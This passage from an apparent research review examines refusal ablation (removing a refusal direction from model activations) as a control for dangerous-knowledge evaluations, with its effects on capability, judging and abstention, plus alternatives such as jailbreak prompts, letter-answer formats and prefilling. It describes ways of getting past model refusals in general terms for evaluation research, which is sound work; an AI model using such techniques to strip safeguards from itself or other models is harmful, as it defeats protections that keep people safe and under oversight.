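Some refusal may survive ablation even if refusal has only one direction. Young points out that later layers may make up for what an edit removes, though the study did not measure this. In the Gemma and OLMo models, rescaling each layer's correction also lets part of the direction back into the residual stream. When Young adjusted one method to allow for this rescaling, refusals fell by 3 to 20 points in the four affected models, but the gap between the older and newer OLMo models hardly changed.

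### Adding a direction and removing it

The strongest evidence for a single mechanism comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations instead of removing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested each of the 11 directions this way on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the original model had refused. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% of both groups. The choice of direction mainly affected the content of the refusals. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about being an AI, even to harmful requests, while the safety directions produced objections about harm or legality.

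The researchers conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses. They also split the activations into 16,384 small features and listed the 1,000 most closely associated with each kind of refusal. Nearly 900 were on all 11 lists. Young cites two other studies that partly support this view. One found that safety refusals can be steered along a single dimension, and the other found that one dominant direction governs refusal in Llama-3-8B while smaller ones adjust it.

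The similarity is partly a result of adding the directions at high strength, since any two directions look alike once both make the model refuse almost everything. At 30% of that strength, the 11 directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen-7B, where adding it left the refusal rate at about half, the same as before.

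Steering and ablation also test different things. Adding any one of several directions may be enough to cause a refusal, but removing one leaves the others, which may still cause it. The steering results are therefore compatible with the poor performance of single-kind directions in ablation. An evaluator who needs to know how many refusals remain after a particular edit has to count them, because neither the steering results nor the geometry can provide that number.

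### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model can stop refusing a harmful prompt without complying with it. In the four larger pairs, Young's edited models refused 32.3% of the harmful prompts on average. A HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the other replies harmful, while WildGuard labeled only 55.8% harmful. So about 68 of every 100 prompts got a reply that was not a refusal, but only about 51 (HarmBench) or 38 (WildGuard) got a harmful one.

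Young's figures do not show how the remaining replies divide between harmless answers, evasions and judging errors. Garbled text accounts for at most 0.6% of any main model's replies. Young cut every reply off at 512 tokens, and about two thirds of the replies that were not refusals reached that limit. This may matter more than garbling, because a judge may rate an incomplete answer as less harmful than a complete one.

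Even people find hedged and partial answers hard to label. In one example from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a user asked how to get rid of bed bugs. The response began with a disclaimer that, as an AI, the model couldn't give specific pest-control advice, then gave general information. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, and the three human annotators disagreed about it. They also disagreed about a reply that asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant.

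A single yes-or-no label hides these differences. The judge in *Residual Paving* (2026), a study of selective edits to refusal, first sorts replies into five classes: harmful, broken, refusing, reframed as something safe, and ordinary harmless. The study then reduces these to refused or not refused for its main results. An evaluator testing knowledge should keep the five classes, because a safe reframing, unlike a broken reply, suggests that some unwillingness remains.

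Evasive replies can make a model look ignorant when they are counted as attempts. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the ablated model refused 10, attempted 190 and got 114 right, an accuracy of 60%. If 30 of those 190 attempts turn out to be polite evasions, the model made only 160 real attempts, and its accuracy on them was 71%. Its possible score without refusals or evasions then ranges from 57% to 77%, instead of from 57% to 62%, so the evaluator is less certain how much the model knows.

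If a reply opens with a warning and then gives the correct answer, the model evidently had the knowledge, so counting the reply as a refusal would understate the model's knowledge. Graders can avoid this by marking the content of every reply, including those that begin with a refusal.

### Keyword counts and judges

The software that chose Young's edits counted refusals by searching for 33 stock phrases, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. Young compared the phrase counts with WildGuard's labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

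$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label "refusal". A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no greater than chance.

Before editing, keyword matching and WildGuard gave the same label to about 92% of replies. Each labelled roughly 80% of replies as refusals, so they would have agreed on 70% by chance, which makes κ 0.73. For the edited models in the four larger pairs, they agreed on about 72% of replies, against 53% expected by chance, and κ fell to 0.40.

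Much of the disagreement came from long answers. Over the full replies of all the edited models, the keyword search counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because stock phrases appeared late in answers that WildGuard had classed as compliance. The gap was about twice as wide for the public edits, where the keyword search counted 22.9% of replies as refusals and WildGuard counted 6.4%. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave almost the same average, but they still differed by 7 points on a typical model, in either direction. An evaluator relying on keywords could reject a usable control because its answers contain disclaimers.

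WildGuard agreed much better with Qwen3Guard, another language model trained as a judge. Their κ was 0.90 for the original models and 0.82 after editing, although two judges can make the same errors. WildGuard may also be connected to the OLMo models, because the same organisation developed them and trained both OLMo releases partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The gap between the older and newer OLMo models was 32.3 points with Qwen3Guard and 36.9 with WildGuard, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

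### What people have checked

Nobody checked the judges' labels by hand in Young's study, so its refusal rates depend on the judges' accuracy. Earlier comparisons with human labels gave mixed results. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three of the researchers labelled replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time (κ = 0.93), and keyword matching had a κ of 0.80. Across all 450 replies, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. In another comparison, which Young cites, WildGuard had a κ of only 0.61 and keyword matching 0.37.

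Neither result shows how accurate the judges are on ablated models. The XSTest comparison has no separate results for edited models, and the same researchers say they checked labels of steered replies by hand but give no agreement figures. Ablation may produce styles of answer that are rare in ordinary models, such as full compliance surrounded by warnings, and style can affect how judges label an answer. Young cites a test in which rewriting harmful replies as stories raised the share missed by WildGuard from 2% to 12% and the share missed by the HarmBench classifier from 12% to 36%. Young also cites a hand check of edited models, which found that a language-model judge overcounted refusals among answers with disclaimers.

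Young recommends that people label a random sample of the replies on which the judges disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree, in case the judges make the same mistake. Labeling a hundred disagreements for each pair of models would be enough to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 6 percentage points.

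## Damage to knowledge, reasoning and judgement

An ablated model that no longer refuses may still be a poor control, because the edit can also change what the model knows, how well it reasons and how it weighs evidence. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found only small changes on most ordinary tests. Some later studies using other edits, newer models or harder tests have found much larger losses.

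### Arithmetic can fall while facts hold

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four public editing tools on sixteen chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. For three of the models, Young had scores from before editing and after editing with three of the tools. One of these tools tries 50 versions of the edit to find one that leaves few refusals and changes the model's predictions little. The other two, A and B in the table, each compute a single edit. The table gives the change in percentage points on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene.

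| Model and edit | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, search | −0.49 | −4.47 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek 7B, single edit A | −0.39 | −0.99 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek 7B, single edit B | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, search | −0.28 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Mistral 7B, single edit A | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, single edit B | −0.32 | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Yi-1.5 9B, search | −1.56 | −18.81 | −1.54 |
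| Yi-1.5 9B, single edit A | −0.69 | +1.51 | −0.75 |
| Yi-1.5 9B, single edit B | −0.03 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

After the search-based edit, Yi lost 18.81 points on GSM8K, more than a quarter of its original score, but only about 1.5 points on each of the other tests. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain a fall of that size, though it could easily explain the 1.51-point gain after edit A. The only other GSM8K change larger than chance would readily explain is DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points.

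Factual multiple-choice questions tolerate a good deal of disturbance. The model only has to give the right option more probability than the others, so an edit can lower that probability from 60% to 50% without changing the answer. In a word problem, the model has to write out several steps, each of which builds on the last, and one slip usually spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability

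$$P(\text{solved}) = p^n$$

On problems that take ten steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right solves about 90% of the problems, while one that gets 97% right solves only about 74%. A two-point drop in accuracy per step therefore lowers the share of problems solved by about 17 points. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which weakens the effect.

Dombrowski and colleagues' ablated models kept their scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, but an ablated model could do so and still have become worse at planning a long laboratory procedure.

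Young suggests that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share some internal mechanisms. But the other two edits left Yi's arithmetic intact, so removing refusal does not always damage arithmetic. Those edits may also have removed less refusal. Young counted the remaining refusals only for the search-based tool, which left 25 out of 100 in Yi, so the three edits can't be compared at equal strength.

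### Models that reason before they answer

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* covers four models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, and the fourth is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The paper compares the original and ablated versions on three difficult, harmless tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and the shortened version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard has reasoning puzzles.

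The ablated model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically losing 5–30% of the original score. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but ten drops out of twelve are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers think the losses suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities.

How they chose the direction may have contributed to the damage. They picked the layer whose direction produced the most compliance with harmful requests while most replies stayed coherent and complete. Arditi and colleagues had also rejected any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. A stricter choice might have done less damage, though nobody has shown this for these models.

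Ablation also stopped some models from finishing their reasoning. The researchers tested two directions, computed from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning itself. On harmful prompts, the unmodified gpt-oss-20b ran out of space mid-reasoning 2.4% of the time. This rose to 4.1% with the reasoning direction removed and to 39.9% with the prompt direction removed. Some of the unfinished reasoning looped or turned to gibberish. The scores on the three harmless tests come from models with the reasoning direction removed, so breakdowns on the scale of 39.9% probably don't explain the losses there.

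The researchers gave unfinished replies a compliance score of zero, which left gpt-oss-20b with an average of 0.56 out of 1 after the more disruptive edit. The replies it finished must have averaged about 0.94. The low overall average therefore reflects broken reasoning more than unwillingness, and it does not show whether the model lost knowledge.

### Measuring how far an edit has moved a model

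Editing tools try to limit damage by keeping the edited model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability the original model gives to token $i$ as the next token, and $Q(i)$ is the probability the edited model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens the original considered likely. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and the original gives them 90% and 10%. If the edited model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. If it gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37.

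The tools normally compute this divergence only for the first token of the reply, because that takes one prediction per prompt. Young (2025) counts a value below 0.1 as excellent preservation, but in the results a low divergence did not reliably go with preserved ability. After the search-based edit, DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of the three models, at 0.043, yet it lost 4.47 points on GSM8K. Yi's divergence was 0.248, and Mistral's was the highest at 0.317, although Mistral lost almost nothing on GSM8K.

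Young's 2026 study of older and newer models had enough edited models to test the relationship properly. It used five tests: GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU, a test of following precise instructions, and two tests of writing short programs. Across the 42 models edited by the study's main methods, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some individual losses were larger, such as a fall of 13.2 points on a programming test in one edited version of OLMo-2-32B.

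Young also measured the shift over whole answers. The original model answered 350 harmless prompts, and Young calculated how probable each token of those answers was under the original and under the edited model. If $y_t$ is token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the average shift is

$$D_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{edited}}(y_t)\right]$$

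where each probability takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given. Small shifts add up. At 0.05 per token, an answer of 100 tokens becomes about 150 times less likely as a whole.

Young then ranked 56 edited models by each measure and compared the rankings with the models' changes in average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger shift always went with a worse change in score, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.03 for the first-token divergence (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24) and −0.48 for the shift over whole answers (−0.66 to −0.24).

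The first token of a reply is often a stock opening, which can stay the same even if the rest is wrong. An edited model may begin a programming answer exactly as before and then write a function that fails. The measure over whole answers includes the tokens that contain the reasoning, so it is more likely to detect such a mistake. Part of the contrast may come from Young's procedure, which kept only edits with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1, a narrow range that makes any correlation harder to detect.

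Even the better measure only loosely tracks damage, because harmless rewording also counts as a shift. The public edits that left less refusal than Young's best had larger shifts (0.085 to 0.151 per token, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best) but didn't lose much ability. An evaluator can use the measure to find suspicious edits but still has to test what the model can do.

The largest losses came when Young tried to correct one method for the rescaling in the Gemma and OLMo models. In Gemma-4-31B, the correction reduced refusals by a further 19.9 points, but its average score fell to 21.4 points below the original model's. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average. Both edits had passed the limit on first-token divergence.

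In the damaged Gemma model, scores fell by 53.0 and 33.6 points on the two programming tests, 10.4 on following instructions and 9.7 on the harder MMLU. The average change was −21.4 points, so the GSM8K score must have hardly changed. An evaluator who checked for damage only with grade-school arithmetic would have accepted a model that had lost much of its ability to program.

### Stronger edits and larger losses

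In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) edited one model at many strengths, which shows how the damage grows as more refusal disappears in a way that one edit per model can't. They started with a version of gpt-oss-20b made by their employer, EdgeRunner AI, which adapts models for military use. Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse, and the unedited model answered only 3% of them.

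The table shows five of the 24 edits. The changes in the last four columns are percentages of the original score, not percentage points.

| Refusals left on 100 other prompts | First-token divergence | Veterans' questions answered (%) | Military tests | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0.21 | 29.6 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +1.1 | −6.9 |
| 57 | 0.43 | 69.5 | −2.0 | −3.4 | +0.3 | −13.0 |
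| 40 | 0.82 | 88.2 | −7.1 | −5.7 | +0.8 | −15.8 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 93.1 | −14.3 | −11.8 | +0.8 | −17.3 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 82.7 | −34.2 | −14.6 | −1.7 | −21.8 |

As the edit got stronger, the model's TruthfulQA score fell well before its scores on the military tests did. At the strength FitzGerald and colleagues chose for their main results, the model answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions and had lost 13% of its TruthfulQA score but only 2% on the military tests. The strongest edit caused the largest TruthfulQA drop, 21.8%. It would make a bad control anyway, because the model answered fewer of the veterans' questions than it had after weaker edits.

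GSM8K scores showed no statistically significant fall at any strength, so accumulated errors can't fully explain where damage appears. When the researchers read questions that only the original model had answered correctly, they found that the heavily edited model reasoned at the same length but "the reasoning was simply wrong more often". They saw no clear pattern in its mistakes.

The damage also varied between subjects. When 49 of the 100 refusals remained, the model's score on one test of combat medicine was almost unchanged, but its score on a test about the C-130 aircraft had fallen by 16.2%. A small loss in chemistry is therefore weak evidence of a small loss in biology.

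The researchers also tested a public edit of Google's Gemma 3 12B, which refused only 7 of 100 harmful prompts and had a first-token divergence of 0.10. It lost an average of 12.3% of the original's score on seven general tests, including 27.8% on GPQA Diamond and 18.2% on GSM8K. At the same divergence, the military model had lost only 0.3% but still refused 92 of the 100 prompts. Edits with the same divergence can therefore differ widely in how much they damage a model and how much refusal they remove.

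All these edits came from one tool, so another method might remove as much refusal with less damage. FitzGerald and colleagues don't report any edits of similar size along random directions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from removing refusal and how much came from making such a large change to the model.

### Changes in judgement

Ablation can also change answers that depend on neither willingness nor knowledge. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models forecast whether share prices would rise or fall over the coming week. Accuracy on such forecasts is close to chance, so a consistent difference between two models' forecasts reflects a bias toward predicting rises or falls rather than a difference in knowledge.

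Fafuła compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with ablated versions, both made by huihui-ai. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same analysts' briefs and debate as the others, then gave a forecast, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. Each model forecast 60 Warsaw shares over 18 weeks, five times per share each week, for a total of 21,600 forecasts across the four models. The original models never refused the task, so ablation had no refusals to remove.

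The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often, but neither forecast any better. The market's rise over the period doesn't explain the gaps, because both models in each pair had the same evidence and the ablated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell.

After ablation, average confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If ablation merely made models bolder, confidence should have risen in both. Both ablated models used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. The rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words in Qwen and from 3.68 to 2.73 in Gemma. But their forecasts were as consistent across repeated tries as before.

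Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before the main run, but the findings about wording are exploratory. The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with edited models from one maker that has not fully published its procedure. It also has no control with a random direction removed, so another edit of the same size might have caused a similar shift.

Some apparent damage can come from how an edited model is packaged. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła found the problem by comparing the formatted prompts token by token, then discarded the affected forecasts and collected them again with the original model's template. An earlier pilot had been misleading because the two versions had been compressed with different software. Ablation appeared to remove low-confidence forecasts in the pilot, but in the clean comparison the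 ablated Gemma made more of them than the original did. Evaluators who download an ablated model need to check that it differs from the original only in its weights.

A shift in judgement can change a test score without any change in knowledge. Suppose a model can't answer any of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to 70 of them is "yes". If it guesses "yes" half the time, it should get about 50 right. If the edit makes it guess "yes" 62% of the time, it should get about 55 right, and the evaluator might attribute the extra five to hidden knowledge. If most of the answers were "no", the same shift would look like damage. Balancing the answers removes this problem in yes-or-no tests, but there is no equally simple fix for open-ended questions, such as whether a procedure is likely to work.

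### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Ablation may also turn some of a model's abstentions, replies in which it admits that it doesn't know, into confident errors.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, shows how much abstention can affect scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and Gemma on only 2.5%, so Llama gave fewer false answers (30.0% against 58.7%). Conditional accuracy, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, was therefore 56% for Llama and 40% for Gemma. An ablated model that stopped abstaining could show the same fall in conditional accuracy without losing any knowledge.

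There are reasons to expect ablation to make a model abstain somewhat less often when it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, such as an invented person, and another asks for something unsafe. The other two are harmless, answerable versions of these prompts. The researchers subtracted average activations to obtain one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals on safety grounds.

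At the layer where the safety and knowledge directions were most alike, their cosine similarity $c$ was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Removing the safety direction there would take away 49% to 63% of an activation that lay entirely along the knowledge direction, since a fraction $1 - c^2$ survives. A simple detector trained to recognise unsafe requests also identified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on the knowledge cases got only 58% to 63% of the safety cases right, where guessing would get half. The safety direction thus seems to carry much of the signal that both kinds of refusal share.

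In addition to studying geometry, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* changes the activations and counts abstentions. Its prompts come in matched pairs, such as a question about who wrote a real novel and the same question about an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting a direction at some of the middle layers reduced abstention on ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. Directions for one kind of abstention also affected the others, while random directions had no effect. However, the experiment subtracted a fixed amount at one layer at a time, whereas ablation removes the whole component along the direction from every layer, so the size of the effect may differ under ablation.

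Ablation experiments give less consistent evidence. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Gemma-2-9B lost its safety refusals but still declined many incomplete or unanswerable requests, so abstention can partly survive ablation. FitzGerald and colleagues gave their models 1,047 machine-written questions, many with invented terms or missing details. The edited military model answered 76.0% of them, up from 4.3% before the edit, and almost never said it lacked the information, whereas Llama 4 Scout said so for 12.1%.

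Ablation may not have caused this apparent failure to abstain. The original military model also gave lack of information as its reason only 0.1% of the time, because it refused nearly everything on safety grounds. These figures don't show whether it would have abstained if it had been willing to discuss the subject. The researchers' software also searched replies for stock phrases before passing them to a judge, so it would have counted an unusually worded "I don't know" as an answer.

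There are few direct tests of this question, and an evaluator who relies on conditional accuracy should run one on the model being evaluated. The test can use harmless questions about invented books, people or places, because the correct response is always to admit ignorance. If the original model admits ignorance on 60 out of 100 questions and the ablated model on only 20, the edit has turned about 40 abstentions into fabrications. A similar share of the ablated model's wrong answers to the dangerous questions might then be answers the original would have withheld because it didn't know.

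### Careless editing or real entanglement

The damage could have two causes, which call for different remedies. The edit may be poorly made, in which case a better one would remove refusal and leave everything else intact. Or refusal may share directions with other things the model does, in which case even the best edit would damage some of them.

Large losses in general ability seem to come mostly from particular edits. Yi kept its arithmetic after two of the three edits. Gemma-4-31B is a better example, because Young counted its refusals after every edit. After the corrected edit, it lost 21.4 points and still refused about 20% of harmful prompts. After an edit that adjusts the weights without using a refusal direction, it refused 0.6%, and its average loss was at most 4.2 points. If removing refusal necessarily destroyed the ability to program, the edit that removed more refusals should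 have done more damage.

The losses on TruthfulQA are harder to attribute to carelessness, because the scores of all 13 models fell even though Arditi and colleagues had checked their directions against harmless requests. Two edits of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B provide a more direct test. huihui-ai made its public version with a rule-of-thumb script that takes the direction from a fixed layer and does not check for damage. An independent replication in June 2026 applied Arditi and colleagues' full selection procedure to the same model.

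| | Original | Rule of thumb | Careful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, out of 39 harmful prompts | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, best answer chosen (%) | 40.3 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA, probability given to true answers (%) | 58.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 |

Careful selection recovered less than one of the six or seven points lost. When the model had to choose the best answer, the gain was six questions out of 817, which could easily be chance. The person who ran the replication had expected careless editing to explain about three quarters of the loss, but it explained about an eighth.

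This comparison probably understates how much a careful edit helps. The careful edit also removed more refusal, and one that stopped at 7 refusals out of 39 might have done less damage. Both edits also delete a difference in means, so the result is little evidence about methods that work in another way. Still, the evidence favours real entanglement between refusal and truthfulness on this test. A true answer to one of its questions often has to contradict what the question implies, and a tendency to push back against a request could plausibly help with both refusing and answering truthfully.

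Better-matched prompts might yield a cleaner direction if the trouble lies in what the direction contains, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pairs of prompts that shared a template gave directions with stronger effects than unrelated prompts did. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, topic-matched prompts failed on Qwen 3.5 2B, while directions from unmatched prompts removed its refusals completely. Part of the usual direction's effect may therefore come from information about the topic.

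Either careless editing or entanglement could have caused the losses in reasoning models, since nobody has compared several edits of those models at equal levels of remaining refusal. An evaluator can avoid much of the damage from careless editing by making several edits and comparing them on harmless tests. Entanglement is the more serious problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because it would do the most damage on subjects close to those the model refuses, and harmless questions are least likely to reveal damage there.

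### What a wrong answer means after the edit

If ablation damages a model, its wrong answers no longer show that the original model lacked the knowledge. In the earlier example, the ablated model got 60% of its attempts right, and correcting for a 5% loss of right answers changed the estimate only slightly. If the edit destroyed 30% of the right answers, the top of the usual range in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the original model could have answered 0.60 / 0.70 = 86% correctly. It would then lack only 14% of the answers, not the 40% suggested by the ablated model's score.

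Evaluators can estimate the damage from matched harmless questions, but the military model's uneven losses show how far off that estimate could be for a different subject. Ignoring the damage is dangerous because an evaluator will conclude that the original model knows less than it does, and may approve the release of a model that someone else could edit more carefully.

Testing a second ablated model, made by a different method, can help show whether a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge or damage from the edit. On GSM8K, one ablated version of Yi scored 52% and another scored 72%, so the less damaged version must have solved many problems that the other failed. If either version reliably answers an open-ended question correctly, the other's failure is no evidence that the original model lacked the knowledge. If both fail repeatedly, the original is more likely to have lacked it, but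 both edits may have removed something the model needed for the answer.

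## Other ways to keep refusal out of the measurement

Evaluators can use methods other than ablation to get answers from a model that would normally refuse. They can change how they ask the question, write the start of the answer themselves, train the refusals away, or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. Each method can go wrong as a control by leaving some refusal in place, reducing the model's ability, or giving the model part of the answer.

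### Asking for a letter

The simplest alternative is to change the format of the question without modifying the model. Epifantsev and colleagues found that two small models refused open questions from WMDP but answered them when told to pick a letter, about as accurately as they answered questions they had never refused.

The instruction to reply with a letter stops the refusals. The researchers took questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form and listed the four options without saying how to reply. The probability that the reply would begin like a refusal was about 0.5. Telling the model that exactly one option was correct left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52, but telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability to about 0.05. An evaluator who lists the options but lets the model reply freely may therefore still get many refusals.

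Asking a question in multiple-choice form also makes the model's activations less similar to the refusal direction. In Llama, activations for open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts and far below the 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. The difference was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which had refused only 67 of the questions compared, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as suggestive.

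They then removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations. On open questions that the model usually refused, this lowered the probability of a refusal word. On multiple-choice questions, where refusal hardly interferes with measuring knowledge, it left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged. If the refusal direction also carried the facts needed to answer, removing it should have made the correct letter less likely. The result therefore supports using ablation as a control.

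However, ablation disturbs the model only about a third as much in this multiple-choice test as in the open questions. With a similarity of 0.035, the part that ablation removes is 3.5% as long as the activation, compared with 11% to 12% in the open questions. Even if the model still picks the right choices after ablation, it could be less able to use the same knowledge when it has to write an answer.

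Even so, multiple-choice questions can help evaluators check whether ablation has damaged a model. Matched harmless questions may miss damage that affects only hazardous subjects, but the original model will usually answer hazardous multiple-choice questions too, so an evaluator can compare the original and ablated models on the hazardous subject itself. In Dombrowski and colleagues' models, those scores moved by no more than 2 points. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ablation changed six models' scores on 1,000 harmless MMLU questions by at most 2.1 points.

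A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what the model could produce unaided. A model may recognise the right reagent among four but be unable to name it without the list. It may also be unable to put the steps of a procedure in order or work out why one of them failed. Multiple choice can therefore show that refusal was hiding some knowledge, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could guide someone through a task needs written answers.

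### Prompts designed to get past refusal

Jailbreak prompts need no access to the weights, so they work on closed models as well as open ones. Some put the request inside a role-play, some use another model's rewording of it, and some put it into code. Researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse, which made many jailbreaks look far more useful than they were.

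Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gave an early warning about this. One published attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When the researchers tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They built a test of 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores each reply by

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

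where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with nothing specific or convincing in it. Because the multiplication happens within each reply, the score doesn't need the assumption that Dombrowski and colleagues made when they multiplied two averages. But a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Five people also rated a sample of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with their ratings, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by an average of 0.48, while the new judge was off by 0.01.

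Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable. They couldn't test this on a model that refuses, because a bad score may reflect either unwillingness or inability. So they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so that only its ability could change. They also gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most.

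Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss more exactly in their study of the "jailbreak tax". They compared each model's accuracy under eight jailbreaks with its accuracy before they made it refuse. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 models, with school mathematics and WMDP's biology questions.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced accuracy. In one of the worst cases, a second model kept rewording the question until Llama 3.1 70B answered it. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, including one that filled the prompt with dozens of example answers on the forbidden subject. How often a jailbreak overcame refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

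Accuracy returned to its original level when the researchers added an instruction to answer after all, so making the models refuse did not itself damage them. Some of the lost accuracy may instead have come from the questions, because rewording can change a problem or drop a number from it. The researchers told the rewording model to leave the question itself unchanged, but it may not always have done so.

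Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks enciphered the question and the weaker Claude models often failed to decode it.

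The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the Claude models, it was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%.

On a strong model, a good prompt may therefore do less damage than ablation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablation typically lowered the models' scores by 5–30%. The two figures come from different models and tests, so comparing them can't show which method is better. A low score obtained with a single jailbreak is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because another jailbreak might have lowered the score much less.

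### Starting the model's answer

Prefilling means writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Models usually commit to refusing very early, so a reply that already begins as an answer is less likely to become a refusal. On Epifantsev and colleagues' open questions, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies.

Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged and needs no training examples, but it can still distort a measurement. The model may begin to answer and then refuse a few sentences later, and a reasoning model may do worse if the supplied opening makes it skip its usual reasoning. An opening that contains part of the answer, such as the first step of a procedure, gives the model a hint. Evaluators should therefore use the same neutral opening for every question and check whether it lowers accuracy on harmless questions.

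Like ablation, prefilling also failed to eliminate false answers from the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues tested.

### The direct test that ablation still needs

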